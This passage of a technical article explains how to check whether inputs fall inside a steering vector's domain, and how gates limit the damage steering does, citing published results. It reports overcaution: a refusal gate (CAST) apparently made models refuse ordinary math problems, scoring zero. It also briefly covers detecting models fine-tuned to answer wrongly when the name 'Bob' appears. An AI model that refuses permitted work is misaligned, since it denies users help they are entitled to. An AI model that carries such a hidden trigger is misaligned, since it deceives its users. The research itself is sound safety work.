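A developer who can't get more data has to alter the covariance. A ridge term adds a constant *c* to the variance in every direction, so each component contributes *z*ᵢ²/(*s*ᵢ² + *c*), which is finite even where *s*ᵢ is zero. Shrinkage mixes *S* with a spherical covariance, which has the same total variance spread equally over all directions:

*S*(shrunk) = (1 − α)*S* + α*m*I

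Here *m* is the average variance per dimension, I is the identity matrix, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this kind of blend to compute probe directions from activations, and weights the two parts equally in one of its settings.

Both methods keep every direction in the score, but the developer has to guess how much to count directions in which the data never varied. With 400 examples, 4,096 dimensions and equal weights, a step along one of these directions adds about 11 times as much to *D*² as an equally long step along an average direction in which the data did vary. These directions dominate the score if α is much smaller, and *D* is little more than straight-line distance if α is close to 1.

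The third remedy is to keep only the *k* components along which the fitting data vary most, which leaves a small covariance matrix that is easy to invert. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong et al., 2025) does this before computing Mahalanobis distances on activations. *PCA leverage* recommends keeping the components with above-average variance, but never fewer than 15 or more than 50.

The check can no longer detect changes along the discarded components. If a page of algebra moves the activation only in directions that hardly vary among trivia questions, its *D*² will look like that of a trivia question. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, measured this loss in an image classifier with 512 features and ten classes, using photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. The top nine components held about 70% of the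 variance and were enough to classify images with the same 94.1% accuracy as all 512. But distance along those nine detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.881, compared with 0.941 for the other 503 components and 0.939 for all 512.

The components that matter most for a task can be the worst for detecting novel inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi had tens of thousands of training images, enough to estimate small variances well. A developer with 400 questions can't simply switch to the low-variance components, because the estimates of their individual variances would be mostly noise.

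### Checking the residual

The developer can instead combine the discarded components into a second score, the length of the residual. The residual is what remains of *x* − μ after subtracting the part along the *k* kept components. In *ViM* (2022), the residual and the Mahalanobis distance both detected unfamiliar images well on a benchmark where methods based on the classifier's outputs did worse.

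ViM also combines the residual with those outputs. It rescales the residual's length so that its average matches the classifier's average top score, then treats the rescaled length as the score of one extra class (*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, 2025). A steering vector has no class scores, so its operator needs two limits, one for *D*² within the components and one for the residual's length. An input that exceeds either limit is outside the domain.

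Plain length weights all discarded directions equally. Di Salvo and colleagues weight them differently by computing a Mahalanobis distance on the residual. They used a small neural network instead of principal components to separate the familiar part of each activation from the residual. Their average AUROC over five tests was 0.860, compared with 0.816 for the plain length of the same residual. But the plain length of the residual from principal components scored 0.850, so the gain over the simplest method was only 0.010. Weighting also brings back the original problem, because it requires inverting the residual's covariance. Even their smallest training set had 1,535 images for 384 features. With 400 questions and 4,096 dimensions, plain length is probably the better choice.

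The limit for the residual has to come from held-out questions. If a developer keeps all 399 components that 400 questions allow, every fitting question has a residual of zero and almost any new trivia question has a larger one. Keeping fewer components narrows this gap but doesn't close it, because the components were chosen to fit those 400 questions.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 200 fitting examples and keeps 10 components. The chemists' warning value is

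*h*\* = 3 × (10 + 1)/200 = 0.165

and the identity turns it into a Mahalanobis distance:

*D*² = 199 × (0.165 − 1/200) ≈ 31.8

Researchers in OOD detection more often set the limit at a percentile of *D*² among familiar inputs. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), *D*² follows a chi-square distribution, as *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (2019) notes. With 10 components (10 "degrees of freedom"), the 95th percentile is 18.3, or *h* = 1/200 + 18.3/199 ≈ 0.097. An input with *D*² = 25 would exceed this limit but not the chemists' limit. The percentile limit rejects one familiar input in 20 by design, while the chemists' limit would reject only about one in 2,300.

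The gap widens as the developer keeps more components. At the chemists' limit, *D*² is always close to 3*k* + 2. Familiar inputs have an average *D*² of *k*, and their spread around it grows only with the square root of *k*, so as *k* rises they become less likely to reach a limit near three times the average. The table shows this for 200 examples, under the same Gaussian assumption.

| Components kept | *h*\* | *D*² at *h*\* | 95th percentile of *D*² | Familiar inputs beyond *h*\* |
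|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.045 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.165 | 31.8 | 18.3 | 0.04% |
| 50 | 0.765 | 151.2 | 67.5 | Practically none |

A developer who copies *h*\* from chemistry and keeps 50 components will therefore catch only extreme departures.

The regression formula also shows that sampling noise matters little at the chemists' limit. The typical error on a new outcome is σ√(1 + *h*), so at *h* = 0.165 it is only 8% larger than σ, the noise that no model could remove. This assumes that the linear relation still holds there. Leverage doesn't measure the greater danger for a probe, which is that the relation changes, as it did between trivia and word problems.

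The percentages depend on assumptions that activations may not satisfy. The chi-square limit treats the mean and covariance as known, but estimating them from 200 examples raises the 95th percentile for new inputs to about 19.8. Li and colleagues note that language-model activations sometimes aren't Gaussian, though none of the alternatives they tried, including mixtures of several Gaussians, did significantly better than a single Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi point out that a classifier's features tend to spread in rays, which a Gaussian describes badly, yet Mahalanobis distance still detected unfamiliar images. Assuming the wrong distribution seems to distort the percentages more than the ranking of inputs. A developer can avoid the problem by computing *D*² for held-out trivia questions and taking the percentile from those values, much as Di Salvo and colleagues do with their validation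 images.

Outliers in the fitting data can also distort the limit. Because the average leverage of the fitting examples is fixed, a few outliers with very high leverage lower the leverage of the rest. They also inflate the covariance, which can make an unusual input look normal. For this reason, *PCA leverage* compares each observation with the median leverage instead of the mean, and tries limits of three to eight times the median.

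### Nearest neighbours and density

Nearest-neighbour distance does not require a covariance estimate, so it works with 400 examples and 4,096 dimensions. Comparing a new activation with all 400 takes about 1.6 million multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter model performs billions for each token.

The distance can be the straight-line distance or the angle θ between two activations as seen from the origin:

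θ = arccos(*x* · *y* / (‖*x*‖‖*y*‖))

Once activations are rescaled to length 1, angle and straight-line distance rank neighbours identically, because the squared distance between two activations is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The choice of measure therefore depends on whether an activation's length should count. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, use angles because lengths at a given layer vary so little. In the four models they studied, the typical variation was between 2.5% and 7.3% of the average length. However, they measured this on a single set of questions, and an angular check would miss an unfamiliar input whose activation was unusual only in length.

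Distances become less informative as dimensions are added. If all 4,096 numbers in an activation varied independently with a spread of 1, a new activation from the same distribution would be about 88 units from the nearest of 400 fitting examples and about 93 from the furthest, so being the nearest would mean little. The effect is weaker in real activations because a small share of the components holds most of the variance. A developer can also measure distances to neighbours within those components, dividing each component by its spread so that the largest doesn't dominate the distance, and check the residual separately.

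An input can have a close neighbour among the fitting examples and still lie just beyond their edge. To help detect this, Khurshid and colleagues average the vectors from the new point to its five nearest neighbours and take the length of the result. The vectors largely cancel when the neighbours surround the point, but not when they all lie on one side.

With bell-shaped hills, the kernel density at a new activation is

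density(*x*) = average over fitting examples *y* of exp(−*d*(*x*, *y*)²/2*b*)

Here *d* is either kind of distance, and *b* sets the width of the hills, which determines how closely the score follows the shape of the data. With very narrow hills, the closest example contributes almost everything, and the score becomes a nearest-neighbour check. With very wide hills, every example counts about equally, and the score depends only on the average squared distance. For straight-line distances, this ranks inputs by how far they are from the centroid. Taking the logarithm of the density also keeps far-away inputs distinguishable, unlike the score that Schultz and colleagues used.

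Dalili and colleagues use a version of this with angular distance. They compute one weighted sum over examples of the desired behaviour and another over examples of the undesired behaviour, then take the negative logarithm of their product. A new prompt gets a good score only if it is reasonably close to both groups.

### Layer, token and class

The same input can pass at one layer and fail at another. The natural choice is the layer where the intervention acts, which is what Dalili and colleagues use. Vogels and colleagues steer at several layers and model the distances at each. They include a layer only if its steering vector, used as a classifier on its own fitting data, has an F1 above 0.7. For probes, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, propose using the earliest layer whose AUROC exceeds the chance level of 0.5 by at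 least 95% as much as the best layer's does. If the best layer scores 0.90, they use the first layer to reach 0.88. They prefer earlier layers because, in their tests, probes on middle layers generalized to new contexts better than probes on late ones.

Scores at different layers also pick up different kinds of unusual input. In the models Li and colleagues studied, scores at the lower layers mostly tracked word rarity, so a check there might reject an ordinary trivia question because it ends in an unusual name. In RoBERTa, the best of the three models, grammatical errors raised the score at earlier layers than errors of meaning did. Sentences that only violated common sense, such as one about a customer serving a waitress, did not raise it at any layer.

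Mallen and colleagues also have a method that avoids picking a single layer. They train a probe at every layer and compute the Mahalanobis distance on the list of probe outputs. A 32-layer model gives 32 numbers, so a few hundred examples are enough to estimate the covariance. They tested this on models they had fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. When fitted only on easy questions with truthful answers, the distance separated hard "Bob" questions from hard truthful ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The approach has the same drawback as discarding components, because it misses any change that doesn't affect the probes' outputs.

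Dalili and colleagues take their reference activations from the last token of the prompt, as do Vogels and colleagues. Activations for the new input and the fitting data must come from the same token position. Tan and colleagues computed their vectors from activations at the answer token, which Vogels and colleagues warn may be distributed differently from those at prompt tokens. A developer with a vector of that kind should run the fitting questions through the model again and record the activations at the last prompt token of each. Otherwise, the check could reject a familiar question because it compares different positions.

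The fitting data for a steering vector also contain two classes, and the developer has to choose which class to measure distance from. Vogels and colleagues measure the distance to examples that show the desired behaviour, because they want the steered activation to end up among them. Dalili and colleagues, in a simpler version of their check, measure the distance to the undesired examples, which makes sense for checking whether an unsteered prompt resembles the ones the vector was meant to correct.

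Pooling the classes around a single average can hide a gap between them, as it did for the middling molecule. If the class averages are four spreads apart along *v*, an activation halfway between them scores *D*² = 0 from the pooled average, but *D*² = 4 from the closer class average, using the spread within that class. Pooling made no difference in Kamoi and Kobayashi's image experiment, where both versions had an AUROC of 0.939. It could matter more for a steering vector, because the developer chose the two classes to differ along *v*, and the vector's effect may be hardest to predict on inputs that fall between them.

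## Can the examples behind a steering vector predict whether it will work?

A domain check is useful only if the steering vector works on some inputs. Some vectors barely work even on held-out questions from their own dataset, and for those it hardly matters how far a new input is from the fitting data. A developer can look for this problem before seeing any user input, because the activations used to compute a vector partly predict how well it will steer.

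### Measuring steerability

The usual test uses multiple-choice questions. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate token a raw score, called a logit. Tan and colleagues define the model's propensity for a behaviour as the difference between two of these scores:

*m* = logit(option that shows the behaviour) − logit(other option)

They measure *m* at seven steering strengths λ between −1.5 and 1.5, average it over the test questions at each strength, and fit a straight line through the averages. The slope of that line is the vector's steerability. With a slope of 2, raising λ by 1 adds 2 to the logit difference, which multiplies the odds of the desired option over the other by e², or about 7.4. A slope of zero means the vector has no effect on average, and a negative slope means raising λ makes the desired option less likely.

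Steerability describes how strongly the model responds, not whether its answer changes. If *m* starts at −6 and the slope is 2, the model still clearly prefers the undesired option at λ = 1.

### Large differences between inputs, datasets and models

At first, researchers mostly reported average effects. Tan and colleagues were the first to examine the slope for each question separately, using 40 datasets and two chat models that are now old, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. In doing so, they found the behaviours for which almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way.

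The answer format explained part of the variation. The researchers had randomised which letter, A or B, stood for the desired option, so the vector should not have favoured either. Steering still worked better when the desired option had a particular letter, which was B for a dataset about accepting changes to one's goals and A for one about self-awareness. They found a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". In many datasets, most of the variation was still unexplained after accounting for both biases.

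They also changed the prompts. In one dataset, they added an instruction telling the model that it believes humans are watching it. Steering usually worked well under the new prompts on the datasets where it had worked well under the original ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.) Steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, especially for Qwen. Vectors carried over somewhat better between two prompts if the unsteered model behaved similarly under both, although this relationship was weak. This is a problem for steering because developers mostly want behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

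The two models largely agreed on which datasets were steerable, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. If so, the cause may be in the examples.

The model matters too, at least for other kinds of vector. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Two of the methods try to replace worked examples in the prompt, such as a list of countries with their capitals. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A task vector is a single activation taken from a prompt with worked examples. It overwrites the model's activation on a prompt without them.

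For only 20% of the combinations of model and task, function vectors with default settings reached 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give. Searching for the best settings raised that share to 52%, and the share for task vectors was 35%. The last two figures are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues reported the best result from each search. Neither method averages differences between paired examples, so the results don't contradict Tan and colleagues. But they are a good reason to retest a vector on each new model, even if the same examples worked well on another.

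### Do the pairs agree on a direction?

The average of the paired differences behind a steering vector represents each of them well if they all point roughly the same way. If they point in many directions, they partly cancel, and the average may represent none of them.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether this explains the failures. They fitted vectors for 36 datasets of the same kind on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs each, and tested them on 500 other questions. About a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They also measured each dataset's directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Datasets with higher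 agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also measures the cancellation directly, by dividing the average length of the individual differences by the length of the steering vector. The ratio would be 1 if all the differences pointed the same way. It was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If the differences all have about the same length, their average cosine with the vector is one divided by this ratio. A typical difference therefore points about 60 degrees away from the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than 75 degrees away in the least steerable. Even the vectors from the least steerable datasets are not pure noise, since 500 random directions would give a ratio of about 22.

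The thesis found no sign that steering fails on some datasets because the differences vary too much in length, which would make any one steering strength overshoot on some inputs and undershoot on others. Relative to their average, the lengths varied about as much in steerable datasets as in unsteerable ones.

Braun and colleagues also measured how well the vector's direction separates the two classes. They projected every activation onto the line through the two class averages and computed

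*d*′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

which is the gap between the classes in units of their typical spread. A *d*′ of 4 means almost no overlap, while at a *d*′ of 1 the classes overlap heavily. This also predicted steering success, and datasets with high agreement tended to have a high *d*′.

More data from an unsteerable dataset probably won't improve steering. In the thesis, vectors from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs for most datasets, so a vector can be very stable as data is added and still steer badly.

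Better prompts didn't help much either. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven prompt formats, some of which added instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format clearly steered better than the others. Yet according to the thesis, formats with instructions produced much higher directional agreement. This is probably because every pair then contains the same two instructions, which add the same component to every difference. A developer can therefore raise the agreement score without improving the vector, and should only compare scores between vectors built with the same format. (One caveat is that all the test questions used the original format, which may have put the other vectors at a disadvantage.)

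### The signal-to-noise ratio

Braun's experiments used one model from 2023. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety, built each vector from half of a dataset, and measured its steerability on the other half at many layers.

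Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖*v*‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector. Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and Tr, the trace, adds up the variances of all the numbers in the activation. If the vector has length 2 and each class has a total variance of 10, the ratio is 4/20 = 0.2. Unlike *d*′, the ratio counts variation in every direction, including those at right angles to the vector. A few hundred examples are enough to compute it because, unlike Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix.

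Across all combinations of model, dataset and layer, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Directional agreement did nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. More elaborate geometric measures did worse, and the intrinsic dimension of the differences (roughly, the number of independent ways they vary) was a weak predictor everywhere.

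A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation in steerability unexplained. It could also have come from something other than the examples, such as some layers having both high ratios and high steerability for every behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the average differences between layers, which left a correlation of 0.74. When they removed the differences between datasets instead, the correlation was again 0.74, but the rank correlation was lower, at 0.56 compared with 0.72 after the layer adjustment. The ratio therefore seems more useful for identifying which behaviours a developer can steer than for picking the best layer for one behaviour.

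Some of the correlation may be built into the measurements. Steerability is the effect per unit of λ, and λ multiplies the vector at its original length, so a longer vector steers more strongly at the same λ. That length is also in the numerator of the ratio. But when Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator alone on the personality datasets, the full ratio was the better predictor in five of the six models. Braun also found that datasets with high agreement had fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Vector length probably doesn't explain this, because changing it should mostly change the size of an effect and not its sign.

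### A synthetic test with a known direction

In a real model, nobody knows the true direction of a behaviour, or whether it has one. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore generated artificial activations in which they had chosen the direction themselves:

*x* = α*v*₀ + sum of β*ᵢvᵢ*

Here *v*₀ is the true direction, and its coefficient α is larger on average in the positive class than in the negative. The other directions *vᵢ* represent unrelated features, and each example has between 20 and 120 of them active. The researchers built a steering vector from 400 pairs in the usual way and measured its cosine with *v*₀. Over 6,000 runs, the rank correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and this cosine was 0.91. The ratio was only weakly related to the number of active features (−0.33), and unrelated to how much the features' directions overlapped (−0.01).

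This result supports the simple explanation that a high ratio means the examples have recovered the behaviour's direction accurately. But the set-up nearly guarantees the result, because widening the gap between the two classes both lengthens the vector relative to the noise and brings it closer to *v*₀. The experiment also assumes that the behaviour has a single direction, which may be false for the behaviours that are hard to steer.

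Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They built vectors only by taking the average difference, and tested them only on multiple-choice questions. They did not check whether steering made the model's free-form writing less fluent, so a vector with an excellent ratio could still produce bad text.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) comes closest to an intervention, because it changed the examples but kept the method the same. It selected 128 examples per class according to how likely they were to come from Tülu-3-8B's training data. On that model, the selected examples steered slightly better than random ones, by 0.009 to 0.014. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same examples did worse than random ones by 0.058 to 0.454. *Genesis Steering* links the loss to weaker separation between the classes, as Braun's results would suggest. But the selection also changed other properties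 of the examples, so the experiment doesn't establish that weaker separation caused the loss.

### Separable activations that don't steer

Good separation between examples doesn't guarantee that later layers will use the difference. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each probe classified more than 93% of examples correctly, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

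Billa proposes a different check, based on the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, to see which token the model would choose if it stopped there. The score is the share of prompts for which the correct token comes first. It needs no training, and it measures whether the output step can already use the information at that layer. Over 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, the highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect, depending on the model. Billa suggests not steering if the score stays below 0.05 at every layer, and considers steering likely to work if it exceeds 0.1 at any layer.

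These correlations are higher than those of the signal-to-noise ratio, but the test was easier because many concepts had scores near zero and no steering effect, which raises the correlation. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher on three others. Across five tasks that were more varied, such as arithmetic and analogies, Billa found a correlation of only 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

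The check also requires the correct answer to be a single token, like "7" or "France". It's unclear how to apply it to honesty or sycophancy, which can be expressed in almost any words. For such behaviours, a developer could use the signal-to-noise ratio to reject poor candidates and then measure steerability at a few layers. That takes more computation, but it would catch a vector that separates the classes but doesn't steer the model.

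### A grade for the vector, not for the next input

All of these measures give one number per vector, or one per layer. That number is the same for every prompt, so it can't be used to predict whether steering will fail on trivia questions or word problems, or which trivia questions it will fail on.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, found that a steering vector with a large average effect can still move some items the wrong way. They tested a vector against sycophancy on Qwen3-14B and compared it with 320 random directions, scaling each one to disturb the model's output on neutral text by about the same amount. The vector's average effect over 128 test items was 4.23 logits, more than that of any random direction. But at least seven items moved 1.5 logits or more in the wrong direction, and when judged by the seventh-worst item, the vector did not beat the random directions. Luo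 and colleagues caution that they don't know how large an improvement their test of the worst items could have detected.

Braun's thesis has further evidence that a dataset's grade is a poor guide to single inputs. Datasets that were easy to steer with a vector from one prompt format were mostly easy to steer with vectors from other formats, often with correlations above 0.8. The correlations across individual questions were much less consistent, and some pairs of formats had negative ones. Two vectors with the same grade can therefore fail on different questions.

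A developer can make somewhat more specific predictions by computing the measures separately for each kind of input users might send. To test the truthfulness vector on word problems, the developer would pair right and wrong answers to them, compute the pairs' signal-to-noise ratio, and check whether their average difference points in the same direction as the trivia vector. A low ratio would suggest that no vector of this type will work well on word problems. A high ratio with a different direction would suggest that word problems need their own vector. Both checks need labelled examples, so they can't cover kinds of input that nobody anticipated. For those, the operator needs a gate that checks each input as it arrives.

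## Does checking the input before steering prevent damage?

A gate is a rule that weakens or switches off an intervention for a given input. For a steering vector, it is a number *g* between 0 and 1 that multiplies the steering strength:

*h*′ = *h* + *g*λ*v*

At *g* = 1 the input gets full steering, and at *g* = 0 the model runs as if the vector didn't exist.

Researchers have built gates on two principles. A relevance gate estimates whether the input needs steering, for example because the request looks harmful or the model seems about to answer wrongly. A support gate measures whether the fitting data contain anything like the input, so it is effectively a domain check. Suppose a truthfulness vector was fitted on trivia questions, and the activation on a math word problem resembles, along one direction, the activations that precede false trivia answers. A relevance gate would apply the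 vector, but a support gate would withhold it if the activation as a whole was unlike any produced by the trivia questions.

### Relevance gates

Adding a refusal vector to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) proposed a gate called CAST to prevent this. They generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired each with a harmless instruction, and found the main direction along which the activations of the two groups differed, which they call the condition vector. For a new prompt, CAST measures how closely the activation lines up with the condition vector, and adds the refusal vector if the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold. An automated search picks the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as harmful.

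On new prompts of the same two kinds, CAST raised the refusal rate of Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful requests but only from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones.

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested CAST on three models, using samples of 100 problems each from GSM8K and MATH500, a set of competition problems. All three models scored zero on both samples, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 81% of the GSM8K sample without steering. The researchers think CAST misclassified the math problems as malicious requests, so the models refused to answer. CAST did well on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Llama answered 90.0% of those, compared with 92.4% without steering. The gate may have failed on math because the math problems were less like its fitting data than the XSTest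 questions were.

Sheng and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and better settings might have avoided the complete failure. But the condition vector is a direction fitted on a limited set of examples, so it has its own applicability domain. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected a rule that triggers refusal when the similarity is *below* 0.048. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.01, so under this rule a prompt could trigger refusal just because it is unrelated to the condition vector.

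Sheng and colleagues propose AlphaSteer, which multiplies each activation by a matrix Δ to produce a steering vector for that input, without using a threshold. They chose Δ so that this vector would be nearly zero for about 14,000 harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for 2,000 malicious ones. With AlphaSteer, Llama solved 84% of the GSM8K sample. However, the harmless prompts included 900 math problems, so math was inside the method's domain.

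AlphaSteer could also behave badly on unfamiliar inputs. To leave the harmless prompts alone, Δ ignores the directions along which their activations mostly vary and responds only to the rest of the activation, the residual. A domain check would switch steering off when the residual is large. AlphaSteer may instead steer strongly, depending on how much the residual resembles those of the malicious prompts.

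Other relevance gates adjust the steering strength gradually. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) introduced DSAS in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. DSAS trains a logistic probe at each layer to separate "source" examples, which show the unwanted behaviour, from "control" examples, which steering should leave alone. The probe's output for each token becomes *g*, so a token rated 90% likely to be source gets 90% of the steering. MERA (Vogels and colleagues) uses a calibrated threshold to decide whether to steer, and steers more strongly when its linear probes predict a larger error. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues object that MERA protects only inputs that already show the desired behaviour, whereas DSAS's control set can include anything a developer wants to preserve.

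A control set reliably protects only inputs that resemble it. A logistic probe gives no warning on an input unlike either set, because it measures only position along a single direction, and its confidence rises the further out an activation lies along that direction.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) checks each number in the activation separately before steering it. It fits one bell curve to that number's values on source examples and another to its values on target examples, which show the desired behaviour. It steers the number only if the source curve is higher at its current value, and skips numbers that barely differ between the two groups. The share of Gemma-3 4B's continuations that were toxic was 6.52% without steering, 3.52% with DSAS alone and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together. The loss of general ability was similar with and without GAPS.

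Applying GAPS to a single number shows the difference between relevance and support. Suppose the number averages 2 on source examples and 0 on target examples, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. At a value of 50, both normal curves are practically zero, but the source curve is e⁹⁸ times as high, so GAPS treats the value as a clear source example and steers it. Fereidouni and colleagues compared GAPS with a range gate, which steers a number only if it is within 2.5 standard deviations of its source average, here between −0.5 and 4.5. The range gate, which works much like the chemists' descriptor ranges, would leave the value of 50 unchanged.

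Adding the range gate to CAST had mixed results. Toxicity rose from 3.70% to 4.52% on Gemma but fell from 3.56% to 2.52% on Qwen-3 1.7B. Gemma did slightly better with the gate on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. It gave the right option an average probability of 0.580, compared with 0.570 for CAST alone.

Even within its domain, a relevance gate depends on the quality of its detector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* describes steering models to admit when they don't know an answer. When gated and ungated steering did equal harm on questions the models had answered correctly, steering gated by a probe increased admissions of ignorance on uncertain errors by 25 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 12 for ungated steering. The advantage was smaller in Llama (29 against 25) and Gemma (17 against 15).

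Gating helped much less on medical questions in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026). The probe put the chance that the model was wrong above 50% at over 93% of intermediate tokens, so the gate allowed steering nearly all the time. The best of three gated versions corrected 45 of 300 answers but made 37 right answers wrong.

Lee and colleagues built something close to a support gate by reversing CAST's comparison. They fitted a condition vector on one category of prompt, such as health questions, and made the model refuse everything that did *not* match it. This also worked on categories absent from the fitting data, such as gambling and malware, because the rule only checked whether a prompt matched the permitted category. It worked better when the permitted category was very different from the others.

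### How COBRAS measures support

Dalili and colleagues ran the fullest test of a support gate, as part of a steering method called COBRAS. They fitted it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They made 5,918 question–answer pairs from the questions and their true and false answers, and recorded the activation at the end of each pair. They labeled an activation as desired if the answer was true and undesired if it was false.

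COBRAS matches the two groups to each other, favouring pairs of activations separated by small angles, and weights each example according to this matching. It uses these weights to compute a new prompt's density score, *u* (described earlier), which is low only if the prompt is reasonably close to both groups.

The raw value of *u* means little by itself, so Dalili and colleagues convert it to a percentile. They compute *u* for a reference set of TruthfulQA prompts, without answers, and define *r* as the share of those prompts that score lower than the new one. The gate is

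*g* = min{1, (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)}

where the developer chooses *p*, the coverage. With *p* = 0.7, a prompt at the 50th percentile gets full steering, one at the 85th gets half, and one with less support than every reference prompt gets none.

The gate also weakens steering on familiar questions. If new prompts come from the same distribution as the reference prompts, their percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average gate value at *p* = 0.7 is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Dalili and colleagues measured 0.851 on TruthfulQA.

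COBRAS computes *g* once, at the last token of the prompt, and keeps it for the whole reply. The check therefore takes little compute, but the steering strength stays the same if a reply starts with trivia and moves on to arithmetic. DSAS would adjust the strength at every token.

Dalili and colleagues also built a simpler gate that works with any steering method. It measures the angle ρ between the new prompt's activation and its 32nd-nearest neighbour among the false-answer examples. To decide what counts as far, it computes the same angle for each false-answer example, leaving that example out of its own neighbours, and takes the 98th percentile as a reference radius. The gate is

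*g* = 1/(1 + (ρ/ρ_ref)²⁰⁰)

The gate halves the steering strength at the reference radius. The exponent of 200 makes the gate almost a switch, so *g* falls from 0.88 for an activation 1% inside the radius to 0.12 for one 1% outside.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with all steering fitted on TruthfulQA. The truthfulness score is the percentage of answers that two judge models rated both true and informative. CAA (contrastive activation addition) is ordinary steering, which adds the average difference between the groups to the activation. SphericalSteer rotates the activation towards that difference.

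| Steering | Gate | Truthfulness score | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| CAA | None | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| CAA | Nearest-neighbour | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | None | 63.5 | 1.0 | 45.5 |
| SphericalSteer | Nearest-neighbour | 61.7 | 47.3 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS | None | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| COBRAS | Nearest-neighbour | 63.6 | 47.7 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS | Density, *p* = 0.8 | 64.8 | 48.6 | 61.6 |

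Ordinary steering raised the truthfulness score by 18.0 points but cut accuracy on GSM8K's word problems by about two thirds. With the nearest-neighbour gate, the model kept 15.6 of those 18 points, and GSM8K accuracy returned to within 0.2 points of its normal level, a difference that is noise on 1,319 problems. The gate also prevented nearly all the damage from the other steering methods, including the two that had reduced GSM8K accuracy to almost zero.

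A careful developer might see less damage than this without a gate. Dalili and colleagues chose the CAA strength that worked best on the target task, and a lower strength would probably have harmed math less. But a developer who tested only on TruthfulQA would have chosen the same strength and missed the harm to math.

Another of their experiments compares relevance and support within one method. Besides its support gate, COBRAS has an alignment coefficient, a relevance gate that weakens steering when the activation already points in the truthful direction. Dalili and colleagues removed one at a time, using *p* = 0.7:

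- Without the support gate, GSM8K accuracy fell from 49.5% to 0.6%, even though the relevance gate was still working.
- Without the relevance gate, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 48.8%, but the share of informative answers on TruthfulQA fell from 88.2% to 52.1%.

Part of that second loss came from stronger steering overall. When the researchers reduced the strength to compensate, 74.1% of answers were informative, still well below the original figure. The relevance gate therefore helped on familiar questions but did almost nothing for math, which needed the support gate.

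### Did the gate detect math or the prompt format?

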